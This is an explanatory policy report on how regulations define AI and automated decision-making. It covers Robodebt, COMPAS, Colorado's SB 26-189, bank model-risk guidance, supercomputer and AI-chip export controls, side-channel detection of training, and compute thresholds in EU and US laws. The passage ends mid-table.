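Officers had used averaging before, but only in limited circumstances and often with the recipient's agreement that the result matched their real income. Robodebt made averaging the default. The first plan covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, and from September 2016 the department sent 20,000 letters a week. Its officers used to complete about that many reviews in a year.

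Pilots in 2015 had shown that only about 40 per cent of people made contact. Because the letters concerned income from up to five years earlier, many went to old addresses or to online accounts that people no longer checked. The department's website had told recipients to keep payslips for only six months. Staff left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters to push people online. There, the program sometimes deleted income they had already declared or counted the same earnings twice because an employer's name didn't match. By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people had debts calculated by averaging, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system. The debt notices did not explain the calculation.

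Officials had known of the legal problem since late 2014, when lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way of assessing income would not change. An appeals tribunal later cancelled individual debts because averages could not prove them. The department corrected those cases but continued with the rest. It stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019, after the government's Solicitor-General advised that they could not establish a debt.

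The government then refunded A$746 million to some 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion. *Accountability and justice*, a paper calling for a royal commission, had earlier estimated that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in debts against about 433,000 people. These totals include everyone with an averaged debt, some of whom may have been overpaid, so nobody knows exactly how many owed nothing. Ministers had expected the package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion. By June 2026, when a court approved another settlement, the scheme had cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). In September, AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reported that about 125,000 people are due compensation, which the government plans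 to exempt from tax.

The harm was more than financial. Newspapers reported in early 2017 on families who received debt notices at Christmas and on a young man's suicide. Holmes called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

### What the missing label would have changed

Few people would call the program AI. The inquiry, quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, described it as "a system of business rules" that could perform only its specified actions. Raymond Sun, a lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, considered it "not technically an AI system" but still relevant to AI regulation.

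In its main proposals on technology, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a consistent legal framework for automation in government services, rather than for AI specifically. Departments would tell people when they automate a decision, explain the process in plain language, offer a clear route to review, and publish their business rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them. An Australian Senate committee likewise notes in *Automated decision-making* (Parliament of Australia) that automated decisions are older than AI and include those made by software that calculates a payment from a formula in a statute.

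Automation greatly increased the harm from a mistake that people had made. Officials chose an unlawful method and then defended it. In 2015 the department ran a manual version of the scheme, in which staff relied on the same employer data and also raised debts when people did not respond. But staff could not have processed 20,000 cases a week by the old method, and the expected savings depended on removing them from the process.

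The inquiry also expected that more sophisticated AI could do even more harm, because of its speed and scale and because its failures would be harder to trace. But Robodebt suggests that even an easily traced method can do harm for years. German banks argue that regulators should treat regressions leniently because anyone can trace how they work. Dividing by 26 is easier to trace than any regression, and in December 2016 the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare organisations, wrote to the minister explaining what was wrong with it, yet the department continued for almost three more years.

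### A reoffending score and its two-variable rival

COMPAS, a commercial tool used in American courts, is far more elaborate. It estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime, and judges may consult its scores on bail, sentencing or parole. As *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* describes it, the input comes from 137 questions, including whether the defendant's parents were ever in jail. The output is a number from 1 to 10, where 8 or more means high risk. The tool had assessed more than a million offenders between 1998 and 2018, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?*

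Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, tested whether this complexity improves the predictions. They recruited people online who had little or no experience of criminal justice and showed them short descriptions of real defendants. Each description gave seven facts: sex, age, the charge, its seriousness and three tallies of earlier offences (Popular Science, *Courts use algorithms to help determine sentencing*). Each participant predicted, for 50 defendants, whether they would commit another crime within two years. The participants were right about 62 per cent of the time and COMPAS about 65 per cent.

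The researchers then fitted a logistic regression with only two variables, age and total number of previous convictions. It performed almost identically to COMPAS. With invented numbers, such a model might calculate

z = 1 − 0.05 × age + 0.2 × previous convictions

and predict a new crime whenever z is above zero. A 22-year-old with one conviction has z = 0.1, so the model predicts that he will reoffend. A 45-year-old with four convictions has z = −0.45, so it predicts that he won't.

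Holsinger, Lowenkamp and others, several of them from the administrative office of the federal courts, objected in a rejoinder that Dressel and Farid had cast doubt on statistical prediction in general. A replication gives that objection some support. *The Limits of Human Predictions of Recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) reported nearly the same results under similar conditions, but the algorithms beat the human participants in three other datasets. The comparison with people therefore doesn't generalise well. The finding about simplicity held up better on the original data, where Lin and colleagues' own logistic regression was right 68 per cent of the time, against 65 per cent for COMPAS.

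The news organisation ProPublica examined the risk scores of more than 10,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. According to *Algorithmic fairness*, a 2025 paper, it found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to have been rated higher risk. It also found that white reoffenders were almost twice as likely as Black reoffenders to have been rated low risk. The two-variable model showed nearly the same bias, although it did not use race. Conviction counts can differ between groups for reasons that include how intensively the police watch them, and a formula that uses the counts carries that difference into its scores.

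ProPublica's measure is one of several definitions of fairness, some of which are incompatible with each other. But whichever measure a court prefers, defendants gain little from a model with fewer variables if it makes nearly the same errors as one with more.

Complexity does cause some problems of its own. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* argues that typing in up to 137 variables for COMPAS invites mistakes, which a defendant may have trouble finding. The formula is also a trade secret, and *Psychological AI* points out that outsiders don't know whether it is a linear regression or something more complicated. If a law covered neural networks but excluded regression, a defendant could not tell whether it applied to his score.

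### Colorado drops "artificial intelligence"

A law can avoid this difficulty if it defines its scope by how people use a program's output. Colorado switched to this approach in 2026. Its AI Act of 2024, SB 24-205, set duties for "high-risk" AI systems, but legislators postponed it until June 2026 and the AI developer xAI challenged it in court. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May, according to Mayer Brown's *Colorado Enacts New ADMT Law Replacing Colorado AI Act* (2026).

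Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) regulates automated decision-making technology. It defines this as technology that "processes personal data and uses computation to generate output" that people use to make, guide or assist a decision about an individual. The output can be a prediction, a ranking, a score or "other information". The definition does not require learning, inference or autonomy, and National Law Review notes that the statute avoids the term "artificial intelligence".

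The main duties apply to "covered" ADMT, which must materially influence a consequential decision. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, and the decision must concern education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care, or essential government services and public benefits. Sentencing is not on this list, so COMPAS meets the definition of ADMT but is probably not covered. As Schuett acknowledged, a list of uses can miss cases that need regulation.

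Without exceptions, the definition of ADMT would include a loan officer's pocket calculator. The drafters therefore excluded several kinds of technology and activity:

- Named tools such as calculators, databases, spell-checkers, firewalls and spam filters are outside the definition.
- Spreadsheets are outside it if they require human analysis and do not use machine learning or large language models.
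- A tool that someone uses only to summarise, translate or organise information for human review is also outside.
- So is a chatbot that nobody markets or intends for consequential decisions, provided that its terms of use forbid them.
- Advertising, content moderation, fraud prevention and checks against money laundering do not count as consequential decisions.

The exception for spreadsheets means that whether the law applies again depends partly on technique. An employer who ranks applicants with a hand-written spreadsheet formula and then reviews the ranking may be exempt, while one who uses machine learning to produce the same ranking is not.

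### A wider category with lighter duties

Colorado also reduced the law's requirements. Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, explains that the 2024 Act required users of AI systems to take steps against algorithmic discrimination. According to Mondaq's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law*, the new law moves away from broad governance duties and impact assessments, which are written reviews of a system's risks.

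In their place, organisations that use covered ADMT must tell people so. If the decision goes against someone, the organisation has 30 days to describe in plain language what role the technology played. That person can ask to correct inaccurate data and to have a human reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and until 2030 must usually give an organisation 60 days to fix a violation first. State laws against discrimination still apply.

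Pressure for lighter rules came largely from business. Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology* reports that companies had criticised the 2024 Act's risk-management duties and impact assessments. The governor convened a task force, which Colorado House Democrats' *House Passes Bill to Establish Colorado's Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* describes as seeking to balance business and consumer interests. The Colorado AI Policy Work Group's framework (2026) already used the term "covered ADMT".

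Changing the category did not require lighter duties. Legislators could have required impact assessments for ADMT, or kept the term "AI system" and required only notices. Support for the bill doesn't show which change people wanted, because business and advocacy groups were each divided, an unusual split. Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026) records that the American Civil Liberties Union's Colorado branch and the Colorado Technology Association supported the bill at the hearing, while the Chamber of Commerce and Consumer Reports asked for amendments.

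The new law's category seems wider than the AI Act's in at least one respect, because its definition plainly fits programs that follow rules written by people. Most state programs that decided eligibility or calculated benefits followed legal rules in this way. Armstrong and Vivek (2026) report in *SB 26-189*, a cost estimate for legislators, that analysts assumed in 2024 that the AI Act would not apply to any existing state system. For the new law, they expect that the governor's technology staff may have extra work to make state agencies comply. This is weaker evidence than the definition, because they don't attribute the work to rule-based programs.

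The new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine warned in May, in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), that xAI's lawsuit could delay it. A court order of 27 April bars the attorney general from enforcing the 2024 Act, or any law amending it, until the state finishes writing its rules and the court issues a decision.

### How bank supervisors define a model

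American bank supervisors have long regulated models without asking whether they are AI. In 2011 they issued SR 11-7, guidance on the risks of quantitative models. It covered both logistic regressions and neural networks used to estimate loan losses. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced it with SR 26-2, which is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

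The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a complex quantitative method that turns data into numerical estimates with the help of theory from statistics, economics or finance. Banks judge a model's risk partly by its complexity and assumptions, and partly by its purpose and how much business depends on it. The guidance describes three main checks:

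- Reviewers examine whether the design and its assumptions make sense.
- They compare the model's outputs with what actually happened, such as predicted defaults with real ones.
- They keep monitoring the model as customers and markets change.

Under the guidance, a bank should apply these checks more strictly to a simple formula behind a large loan portfolio than to a complicated one that has little influence. The guidance also warns that an accurate model can carry high risk if people misuse it. It is not binding, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it.

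SR 26-2 excludes simple arithmetic, such as spreadsheet calculations, and deterministic rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. A footnote also excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. The regulators say they excluded both because the technologies are "novel and rapidly evolving". Other AI models remain in scope. The regulators expect banks to choose suitable controls for excluded tools under their own risk policies.

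This reasoning could be criticized for removing guidance where banks have the least experience. It is also the opposite of the European Commission's reasoning, which excludes some methods partly because they are old. A method's age does not indicate how much damage a wrong answer would do.

A better argument for the regulators' exclusion of generative models is that their output can be harder to check. Reviewers can compare a predicted default rate with the real one, but a chatbot's written advice has no single correct value. Detailed guidance on these models might also soon be out of date. But if a bank asked a language model to estimate each applicant's chance of default, SR 26-2 would still exclude the model because it is generative, even though reviewers could test its estimates in the usual way.

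### The welfare calculation under three sets of rules

If a Colorado agency ran the Robodebt program, the program would meet the definition of ADMT, because it processes personal data and produces a figure that determines what someone owes. The exception for calculators probably wouldn't apply, because the program also compares records and raises debts. The spreadsheet exception requires human analysis, which Robodebt was designed to avoid.

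Colorado's law would probably reach the program, but a court might have to confirm it because doubts remain about the decision and the agency. Recalculating someone's past entitlement and cutting their current benefit looks like a decision about public benefits, but it is less clear that demanding a debt from someone who left the system years ago is one. The agency might also argue that the program prevents fraud, since the Australian budget presented the package as "fraud prevention and debt recovery". And the law's duties apply to a "person doing business in Colorado", which is an odd description of a state agency, though Armstrong and Vivek assume that agencies will have to comply.

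SR 26-2 applies only to banks, so a comparable case would be a bank that divides a customer's yearly income by 26 to decide how much to lend. The guidance explicitly excludes simple arithmetic such as this division, although one could argue that the calculation contains an economic theory, namely that people earn steadily. The bank's reviewers would have no reason under SR 26-2 to examine the calculation, even though the recommended checks would quickly expose the error of assuming steady earnings. A reviewer could ask whether income arrives evenly, or compare the averages with a few hundred people's payslips.

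The European definition excludes the program because people wrote all its rules and because the Commission treats estimates based on simple averages as too basic to count as AI. The AI Act's strict duties for decisions about public benefits would therefore not apply.

| Program | Colorado SB 26-189 | SR 26-2, if a bank used a similar program | EU AI Act definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt's averaging | Probably covered | Outside, as simple arithmetic | Outside |
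| Two-variable reoffending model | ADMT, but sentencing is not a listed use | Probably a model, unless too simple to be "complex" | Disputed, like the credit score |
| Language model that ranks loan applicants | Covered | Outside, as generative AI | AI system |

Even if Colorado's law had applied, it might not have prevented the harm. The explanations it requires would have helped people who could not work out where their debts came from, and a human reviewer would have had to consider the available evidence, such as payslips, rather than default to the program's answer. But people must ask for that review after the decision, and many Robodebt letters never reached the right person. An impact assessment under the 2024 Act might have caught the problem before the first letter went out, if the Act had applied to a program of fixed rules. The assessment would also have depended on officials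 to report the problem honestly, and the Australian departments had left their own lawyers' warning out of the proposal to Cabinet.

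## Supercomputer export controls and telling AI apart from other computing

The Robodebt calculation would have run on any office computer. The United States has restricted exports of the fastest computers since the Cold War, for reasons that for most of that time had little to do with AI. Officials worried about code-breaking, conventional weapons and above all nuclear weapons, which physicists can partly test by simulation.

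### Simulation after the end of nuclear tests

Until 1992, the United States could check that its aging nuclear weapons still worked by exploding one underground. It stopped testing that year, and in 1996 dozens of countries signed a treaty against all nuclear test explosions, though the treaty has never come into force. American weapons laboratories turned to what they call stockpile stewardship, in which they inspect old weapons, run experiments that involve no nuclear explosion, and use the results, along with records of past tests, in very large simulations. ITIF's *A New Frontier* (2022), a report from a Washington technology think tank, describes helping to manage the arsenal as the "foremost mission" of El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California.

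These programs are physics simulations like the heated-rod program, but with much harder equations. Physicists know some quantities in the equations only roughly, so they compare the results with measurements from real explosions and correct the program where the two disagree. A fast computer is therefore of limited use to a country without test data, as McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) explain to the US Congress in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*. Few countries have such data, and they guard it closely. A country with test data can use simulation to carry out fewer tests or none, which also helps it hide its progress.

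The US Department of Energy came to a similar view in a June 1998 study. *Export Controls* (1998), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO (then the General Accounting Office), summarises the study. The department thought faster computers would help China's weapons programme most, particularly if all testing stopped. India and Pakistan had tested weapons the month before, and the test data meant they could now make better use of computers. Russia had less to gain because of its long testing experience. A new nuclear state would probably build only simple weapons, for which personal computers were adequate.

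How dangerous a computer was thus depended heavily on what its owner already knew. Export officials measured the computer instead because they could not easily measure that knowledge.

### Theoretical operations per second

From 1991 to 2006, the unit was the MTOPS, a million theoretical operations per second. Officials called the operations theoretical because they calculated the rate from the machine's design instead of timing a real program. An exporter needed a licence for any computer above a certain limit. From 1996 the limit depended on the destination, and countries such as Russia, China, India and Pakistan had one limit for military buyers and a higher one for civilians. McLoughlin and Fergusson record the main changes:

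| Year | Limit in MTOPS | Exports it applied to |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | Exports in general |
| 1994 | 1,500 | Exports in general |
| 1996 | 2,000 military, 7,000 civilian | Russia, China, India, Pakistan and similar destinations |
| 1999 | 6,500 military, 12,300 civilian | The same |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | The same, for all buyers |
| 2001 | 85,000 | The same |
| 2002 | 190,000 | The same |

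The limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years because ordinary computers kept catching up with it. By 2004 a new desktop computer reached 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, at least 30 times the speed that required a licence under the 1992 rule. The 2002 increase reportedly followed the arrival of Intel's Itanium processor, because a popular server with 32 of these processors reached about 190,000 MTOPS.

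GAO objected that the government justified these increases by showing that the computers were widely available, without working out what a buyer could do with them. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) makes the same objection to that year's increase. The Energy Department's study gives the objection some support. In 1998 the department thought India and Pakistan could make better use of machines of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS in their weapons programmes. Four years later, exporters could sell both countries computers more than 45 times as fast as the top of that range without a licence, although weapons simulations were no less useful to them.

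The Commerce Department, which runs the controls, answered that a limit only works if it is set above what buyers can get elsewhere. This defence was weak in 1998, when GAO found that American companies had almost no foreign competition in the restricted countries. It became stronger as buyers learned to link cheap machines into clusters. Commerce also argued that computing power was secondary for many military uses. The Defense Department disagreed and called high-performance computing an "enabling technology" for modern warfare. When GAO asked Commerce for its evidence, it cited only a 1995 Stanford study.

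Some buyers evaded the rules. Russia's nuclear weapons laboratory at Sarov obtained IBM computers without a licence (16 according to McLoughlin and Fergusson, 17 according to GAO (1998)). After two years of negotiations, Russia moved them to a commercial computing centre in the same town.

### A measure designed for simulation

In April 2006 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security replaced the MTOPS with a measure called Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), which some 40 countries had agreed on the previous December. The old formula gave credit for operations on short numbers, which cheap processors performed in large quantities to handle sound and video. In Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), officials estimate that this overstated the machines' capability for scientific work by as much as a factor of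 two. The new formula counts only additions and multiplications of numbers at least 64 bits long:

APP = W₁ × R₁ + W₂ × R₂ + … + Wₙ × Rₙ

R is the number of such operations a processor can perform each second, in trillions. W is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers, and 0.3 for other processors. The weights reflect how close each type came to its theoretical speed on programs that mattered for national security. The result is in weighted teraflops, and the limit in 2006 was 0.75.

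The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) calculates scores for several machines, including the Cray XT3, whose processors ran at 2.6 billion ticks a second and produced two 64-bit results per tick. Each processor performed 0.0052 trillion operations a second and scored 0.3 × 0.0052 = 0.00156. A machine with 1,024 processors scored about 1.6, well over the limit, while one with 480 scored just under it.

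The XT3's processors communicated over a custom Cray network. If a buyer connected similar processors with ordinary Ethernet cables, the formula counted only the fastest box in the cluster. A cluster of four-processor boxes therefore scored 0.006, however many boxes it had. The Bureau knew that this left powerful clusters uncontrolled, but Chinese institutions had already built some of the world's fastest clusters from parts anyone could buy.

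A computer that cannot do 64-bit arithmetic has an APP of zero. That was reasonable for a rule about simulation, but it meant the official measure of a dangerous computer left out the arithmetic on shorter numbers that most AI now runs on. APP is still used alongside newer measures, and in August 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security required exporters to state a controlled computer's APP when applying for a licence.

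### Long numbers and short numbers

A computer stores a number in a fixed quantity of bits, and more bits allow more precision. The standard 64-bit format keeps about 16 significant decimal digits, the common 16-bit format about three, and 8-bit formats one or two.

Simulations usually need the long format because small errors accumulate over many steps. Suppose a segment of the heated rod is at 40 degrees and should warm by 0.01 degrees at the next tick. Near 40, neighbouring numbers in the 16-bit format are about 0.03 apart, so the computer rounds the new temperature back to 40. If the same thing happens at every later tick, the segment never warms. In the 64-bit format the gap is less than a hundred-trillionth of a degree, so the computer keeps the increase.

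Neural networks tolerate much rougher arithmetic. Each unit adds up many products, so rounding errors partly cancel, and training keeps adjusting the network's numbers to the remaining errors. During training, as with the rod, a small adjustment can vanish when the computer adds it to a much larger number, so engineers often keep a more precise copy of the network's numbers while doing most of the multiplication in 8 or 16 bits. This saves a great deal of money because short numbers take up less memory and need smaller circuits, so more circuits fit on a chip.

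The same chip can run simulations and neural networks because both consist largely of multiplications and additions that can run in parallel. Most AI training uses graphics processors (GPUs), which were first developed to draw images. Nvidia's H200, a GPU for data centres, can perform about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations or 67 trillion 64-bit operations. Frontier, a supercomputer that the US government built largely for science, was the fastest in the world in 2022 at about 1.1 exaflops, or 1.1 billion billion 64-bit operations a second. According to ClearanceJobs' *World's Fastest Supercomputer Is at the Department of Energy's Oak Ridge* (2022), it also led a separate ranking based on the number formats common in AI, at 6.88 exaflops.

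Some chip designs now separate the two uses. Nvidia's B300, a newer chip aimed at AI, performs little more than one trillion 64-bit operations a second. It would rank far below the H200 by APP, although it is much faster at AI.

### Separate tests for supercomputers and AI chips

AI became an explicit reason for the controls in October 2022, when the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China, but the older concern about nuclear weapons remained. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) mentions the "computational loads necessary to model nuclear explosions" as well as AI for military decisions and surveillance. It also tightened the rules for 28 Chinese organisations already on a restricted list, including four that the government had listed in 2015 over supercomputers it believed were being used for nuclear weapons work.

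The 2022 rule has separate tests for complete supercomputers and chips. It defines a supercomputer as a system that can perform at least 100,000 trillion 64-bit operations a second, or twice as many 32-bit ones, within about 1,200 cubic metres. Exporters need a licence to send certain parts to China for use in such a machine. A system of about 1,500 H200 chips would qualify at its peak speed.

The chip test applies whatever the buyer wants the chip for. It multiplies the number of operations a second, in trillions, by the length of each operation in bits, and uses the format that gives the highest result. Officials later named this measure total processing performance (TPP). The main limit is 4,800, and until October 2023 a chip also had to exchange data with other chips above a certain speed. The H200's scores are:

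| Format | Trillion operations a second | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | about 2,000 | 2,000 × 8 = 16,000 |
| 16-bit | about 1,000 | 1,000 × 16 = 16,000 |
| 64-bit | about 67 | 67 × 64 ≈ 4,300 |

Multiplying by length stops a chip from scoring twice as high just because its operations are half as long. The H200 scores more than three times the limit because of its short-number arithmetic, and its 64-bit arithmetic alone would leave it just under. The chip test therefore fits AI better than APP does, but it still measures arithmetic, so it covers a chip whether the buyer plans to train a language model or simulate car crashes.

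The limits have since changed less than the policy on who may buy. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that also covered the weights of some AI models (the numbers that training produces). The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. In January 2026 officials began to consider sales of some chips to China case by case instead of presuming refusal. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) lists the H200 among the eligible products, subject to outside testing in the United States and checks on remote users.

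### Renting instead of buying

Those checks respond to a gap in the older controls. A Chinese company that could not import advanced chips could rent time on them in another country and send its programs over the internet. The Bureau had advised in 2009 and 2014 that renting out computing power this way was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

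A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 largely closes the gap. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at a combined TPP of 12,000,000, or about 750 H200s. Data centres that work together as a single system count as one. Operators that already provide this much computing power to such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence.

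The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because officials suspect that companies there pass chips on. Certain American-owned buyers are exempt. The rule formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the category for model weights. The export rules therefore control more computing power than before but have lost one of their few categories specific to AI.

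In January, officials called these chips "AI commodities". The Bureau of Industry and Security's November announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), calls them "super intelligence (SI) chips", while Wiley's lawyers write of supercomputing. Exporters have to add up the same TPP whichever name is used. The choice of measure matters much more, since APP would miss a fast AI chip with no 64-bit arithmetic.

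The remote-access threshold applies to computing power in general, so a Chinese carmaker running crash simulations could exceed it. The rule is therefore too broad if its purpose is to slow Chinese AI, but less so if officials also worry about weapons simulation. Morrison Foerster mentions a "commercial recommender exception", apparently for programs that suggest products or videos. To use such an exception, a data centre would have to show what kind of program its customer is running.

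### Why a limit on training requires a way to recognise it

Export controls keep chips away from certain users, so officials usually don't have to identify the programs. A treaty that limited AI training would be harder to enforce, because the countries that signed it would presumably keep their chips for other work. Proposals often set the limit as a number of training operations. Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre and estimate how many operations they perform in a month, but they couldn't tell from that estimate alone whether the operator had used them for training, a climate simulation, or inference, which means running a finished model to answer users' questions.

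The treaty would restrict hospitals and weather services as well as AI laboratories if inspectors treated all of this computing as training. But if they accepted the operator's description, anyone could evade the limit by calling a training run something else.

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose that companies renting out computing power should do the checking. They think the billing records and basic technical data these companies already hold are probably enough to recognise large-scale training and estimate its size, without reading the customer's code or data. To learn finer details, such as what data a model was trained on, the companies would need access they don't now have. The proposal suits a national law better than a treaty between rivals, because a government might not trust records from a company that answers to the other side. Some AI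 developers also own their data centres, so they have no outside provider to check them.

Computers can identify programs from this sort of technical data. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) used readings from 3,430 jobs on a research supercomputer, including memory use, temperature and power. From a one-minute sample, the best method identified which of 26 types of neural network was running about 93 per cent of the time. However, all the jobs were AI, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method could tell AI from other computing. The readings also came from software on the computer, which an operator might control.

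### Recognising training from a chip's power supply

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, tried a measurement that doesn't depend on the operator's software. They clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200 chip and recorded changes in the current ten million times a second, for five seconds at a time. The chip ran 17 openly available language models with 4 billion to 21 billion parameters. They recorded each model ten times during inference and ten times during each of three kinds of training, making 680 recordings in all. Another 250 recordings covered 25 non-AI workloads, including sorting, generating random numbers, multiplying large matrices and leaving the chip idle.

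Gargiulo and Kulp calculated 30 features from each of the 930 recordings, mostly describing how much the current varied at different frequencies. They then trained a two-stage classifier. The first stage separates AI from non-AI workloads, and the second separates AI training from inference. Each stage is a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. They tested the classifier by repeatedly leaving some models out of the training data and classifying the recordings of those models. It correctly identified workloads as training, inference or non-AI 97 per cent of the time. Always guessing "training", the most common category, would have been right 55 per cent of the time.

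Training is recognisable because it includes steps that inference lacks. In the forward pass, which inference also uses, the chip runs data through the network to get an output. In the backward pass, it works out how each of the network's numbers contributed to the error. In the optimizer update, it changes those numbers. The first two steps keep the arithmetic circuits busy with huge amounts of multiplication. The update does only a little arithmetic on each number but has to fetch billions of them from memory and write them back. Gargiulo and Kulp expect memory speed to limit the update, which would explain why the current becomes quieter. The cycle repeats with each batch of data, so the dips recur.

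These changes are slow for electronics, so inspectors might not need expensive equipment to detect them. When Gargiulo and Kulp kept only one in every 256 measurements, accuracy was still about 95 per cent.

All the recordings came from one chip, and Gargiulo and Kulp acknowledge that the method may not carry over to other hardware. Developers train the largest models on many thousands of chips that regularly exchange results, which could change the pattern of the current. The inference was also simpler than a chatbot's, because the models processed blocks of existing text and did not write replies word by word.

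The non-AI workloads are a more serious weakness for a treaty. Most were short, basic operations that the chip repeated throughout the recording. A full weather or engineering simulation combines many operations and may pause regularly to exchange data between processors, so some simulations might produce dips like those of training. The study is therefore better evidence that a probe can separate training from inference than that it can separate AI from scientific computing.

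Some of the non-AI operations were building blocks of neural networks, such as multiplying tables of 16-bit numbers. Gargiulo and Kulp count such an operation as non-AI when it runs alone and as part of an AI workload when it runs inside a language model. This is reasonable, but it makes the boundary depend on the whole program, as it did for the European Commission's simulation with a learned component.

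Even with 97 per cent accuracy, inspectors who took one recording from each of 10,000 chips would misclassify about 300 of them if the error rate stayed the same. Some of those errors, such as mistaking inference for a simulation, would not matter to the treaty, and further recordings could correct others. But if an unusual simulation resembled training, measuring it again might repeat the mistake. Gargiulo and Kulp also found that training is harder to detect when an operator disguises it.

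A probe of this kind identifies a method of computing, and a treaty might permit some uses of that method. Meteorologists who train a weather model on past observations also run forward passes, backward passes and updates. All the AI recordings in the study came from language models, so it did not test whether a classifier could tell language model training from weather model training. Unless another check could tell them apart, negotiators would have to either apply the limit to the weather model or let its developers prove what they were training.

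## Defining dangerous models by the amount of training computation

Legislators in Europe and the United States already use the number of operations in training to decide which AI models might cause a catastrophe. A developer whose model passes a compute threshold takes on extra duties, such as assessing the model's dangers and reporting serious incidents, but the laws don't cap training, as a treaty might. The developer can calculate the number of operations from its own records, so nobody has to recognise the training run from outside.

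### Estimating the operations

For a language model, engineers use a rule of thumb:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, and a token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the forward pass uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, or two operations. The backward pass takes about twice as many, so the total is about six operations per parameter per token.

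Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, a language model it released in 2024, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The model has 405 billion parameters, so its training took an estimated 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion operations, or about 3.8 × 10^25. That is almost four times the European threshold of 10^25 but well below the 10^26 threshold in American laws.

Developers normally choose the size of the model and the amount of training text before training begins, so they can predict the total computation. Size alone is a poor guide to that total, because a small model can be trained on a great deal of text. The European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models list eight reference models with only 600 million to 3.8 billion parameters. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that training these models took between 7.5 × 10^22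 and 6.5 × 10^23 operations.

The rule needs adjusting for some newer models. Many use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, so engineers count only that fraction. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many trial answers, which takes about two operations per parameter per token instead of six. A developer can also estimate the total from the hardware. If 10,000 H200 chips run at 40 per cent of their maximum 16-bit speed, they perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second and pass 10^25 operations in about 29 days.

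### The European and American thresholds

Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and is classed as posing systemic risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the model's provider must notify the Commission and take steps to make the model safe and secure. The provider can rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Commission can also designate a general-purpose model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

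California's SB 53, passed in September 2025, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. The heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. Smaller developers whose models exceed the threshold must still publish basic facts about each new model and report serious incidents.

New York and Illinois copied most of this. New York's RAISE Act originally covered distilled models, which learn from a larger model's output, and applied only if the computation cost at least $100 million. Amendments in March 2026 removed both provisions, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls Illinois SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed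 on 6 July, the first law to require outside audits of large developers. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a broad discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act in June 2026. They introduced its rules for advanced models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July, and the House referred the bill to committee the same day.

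| Rule | Threshold | Wording that limits it | How the result or the number can change |
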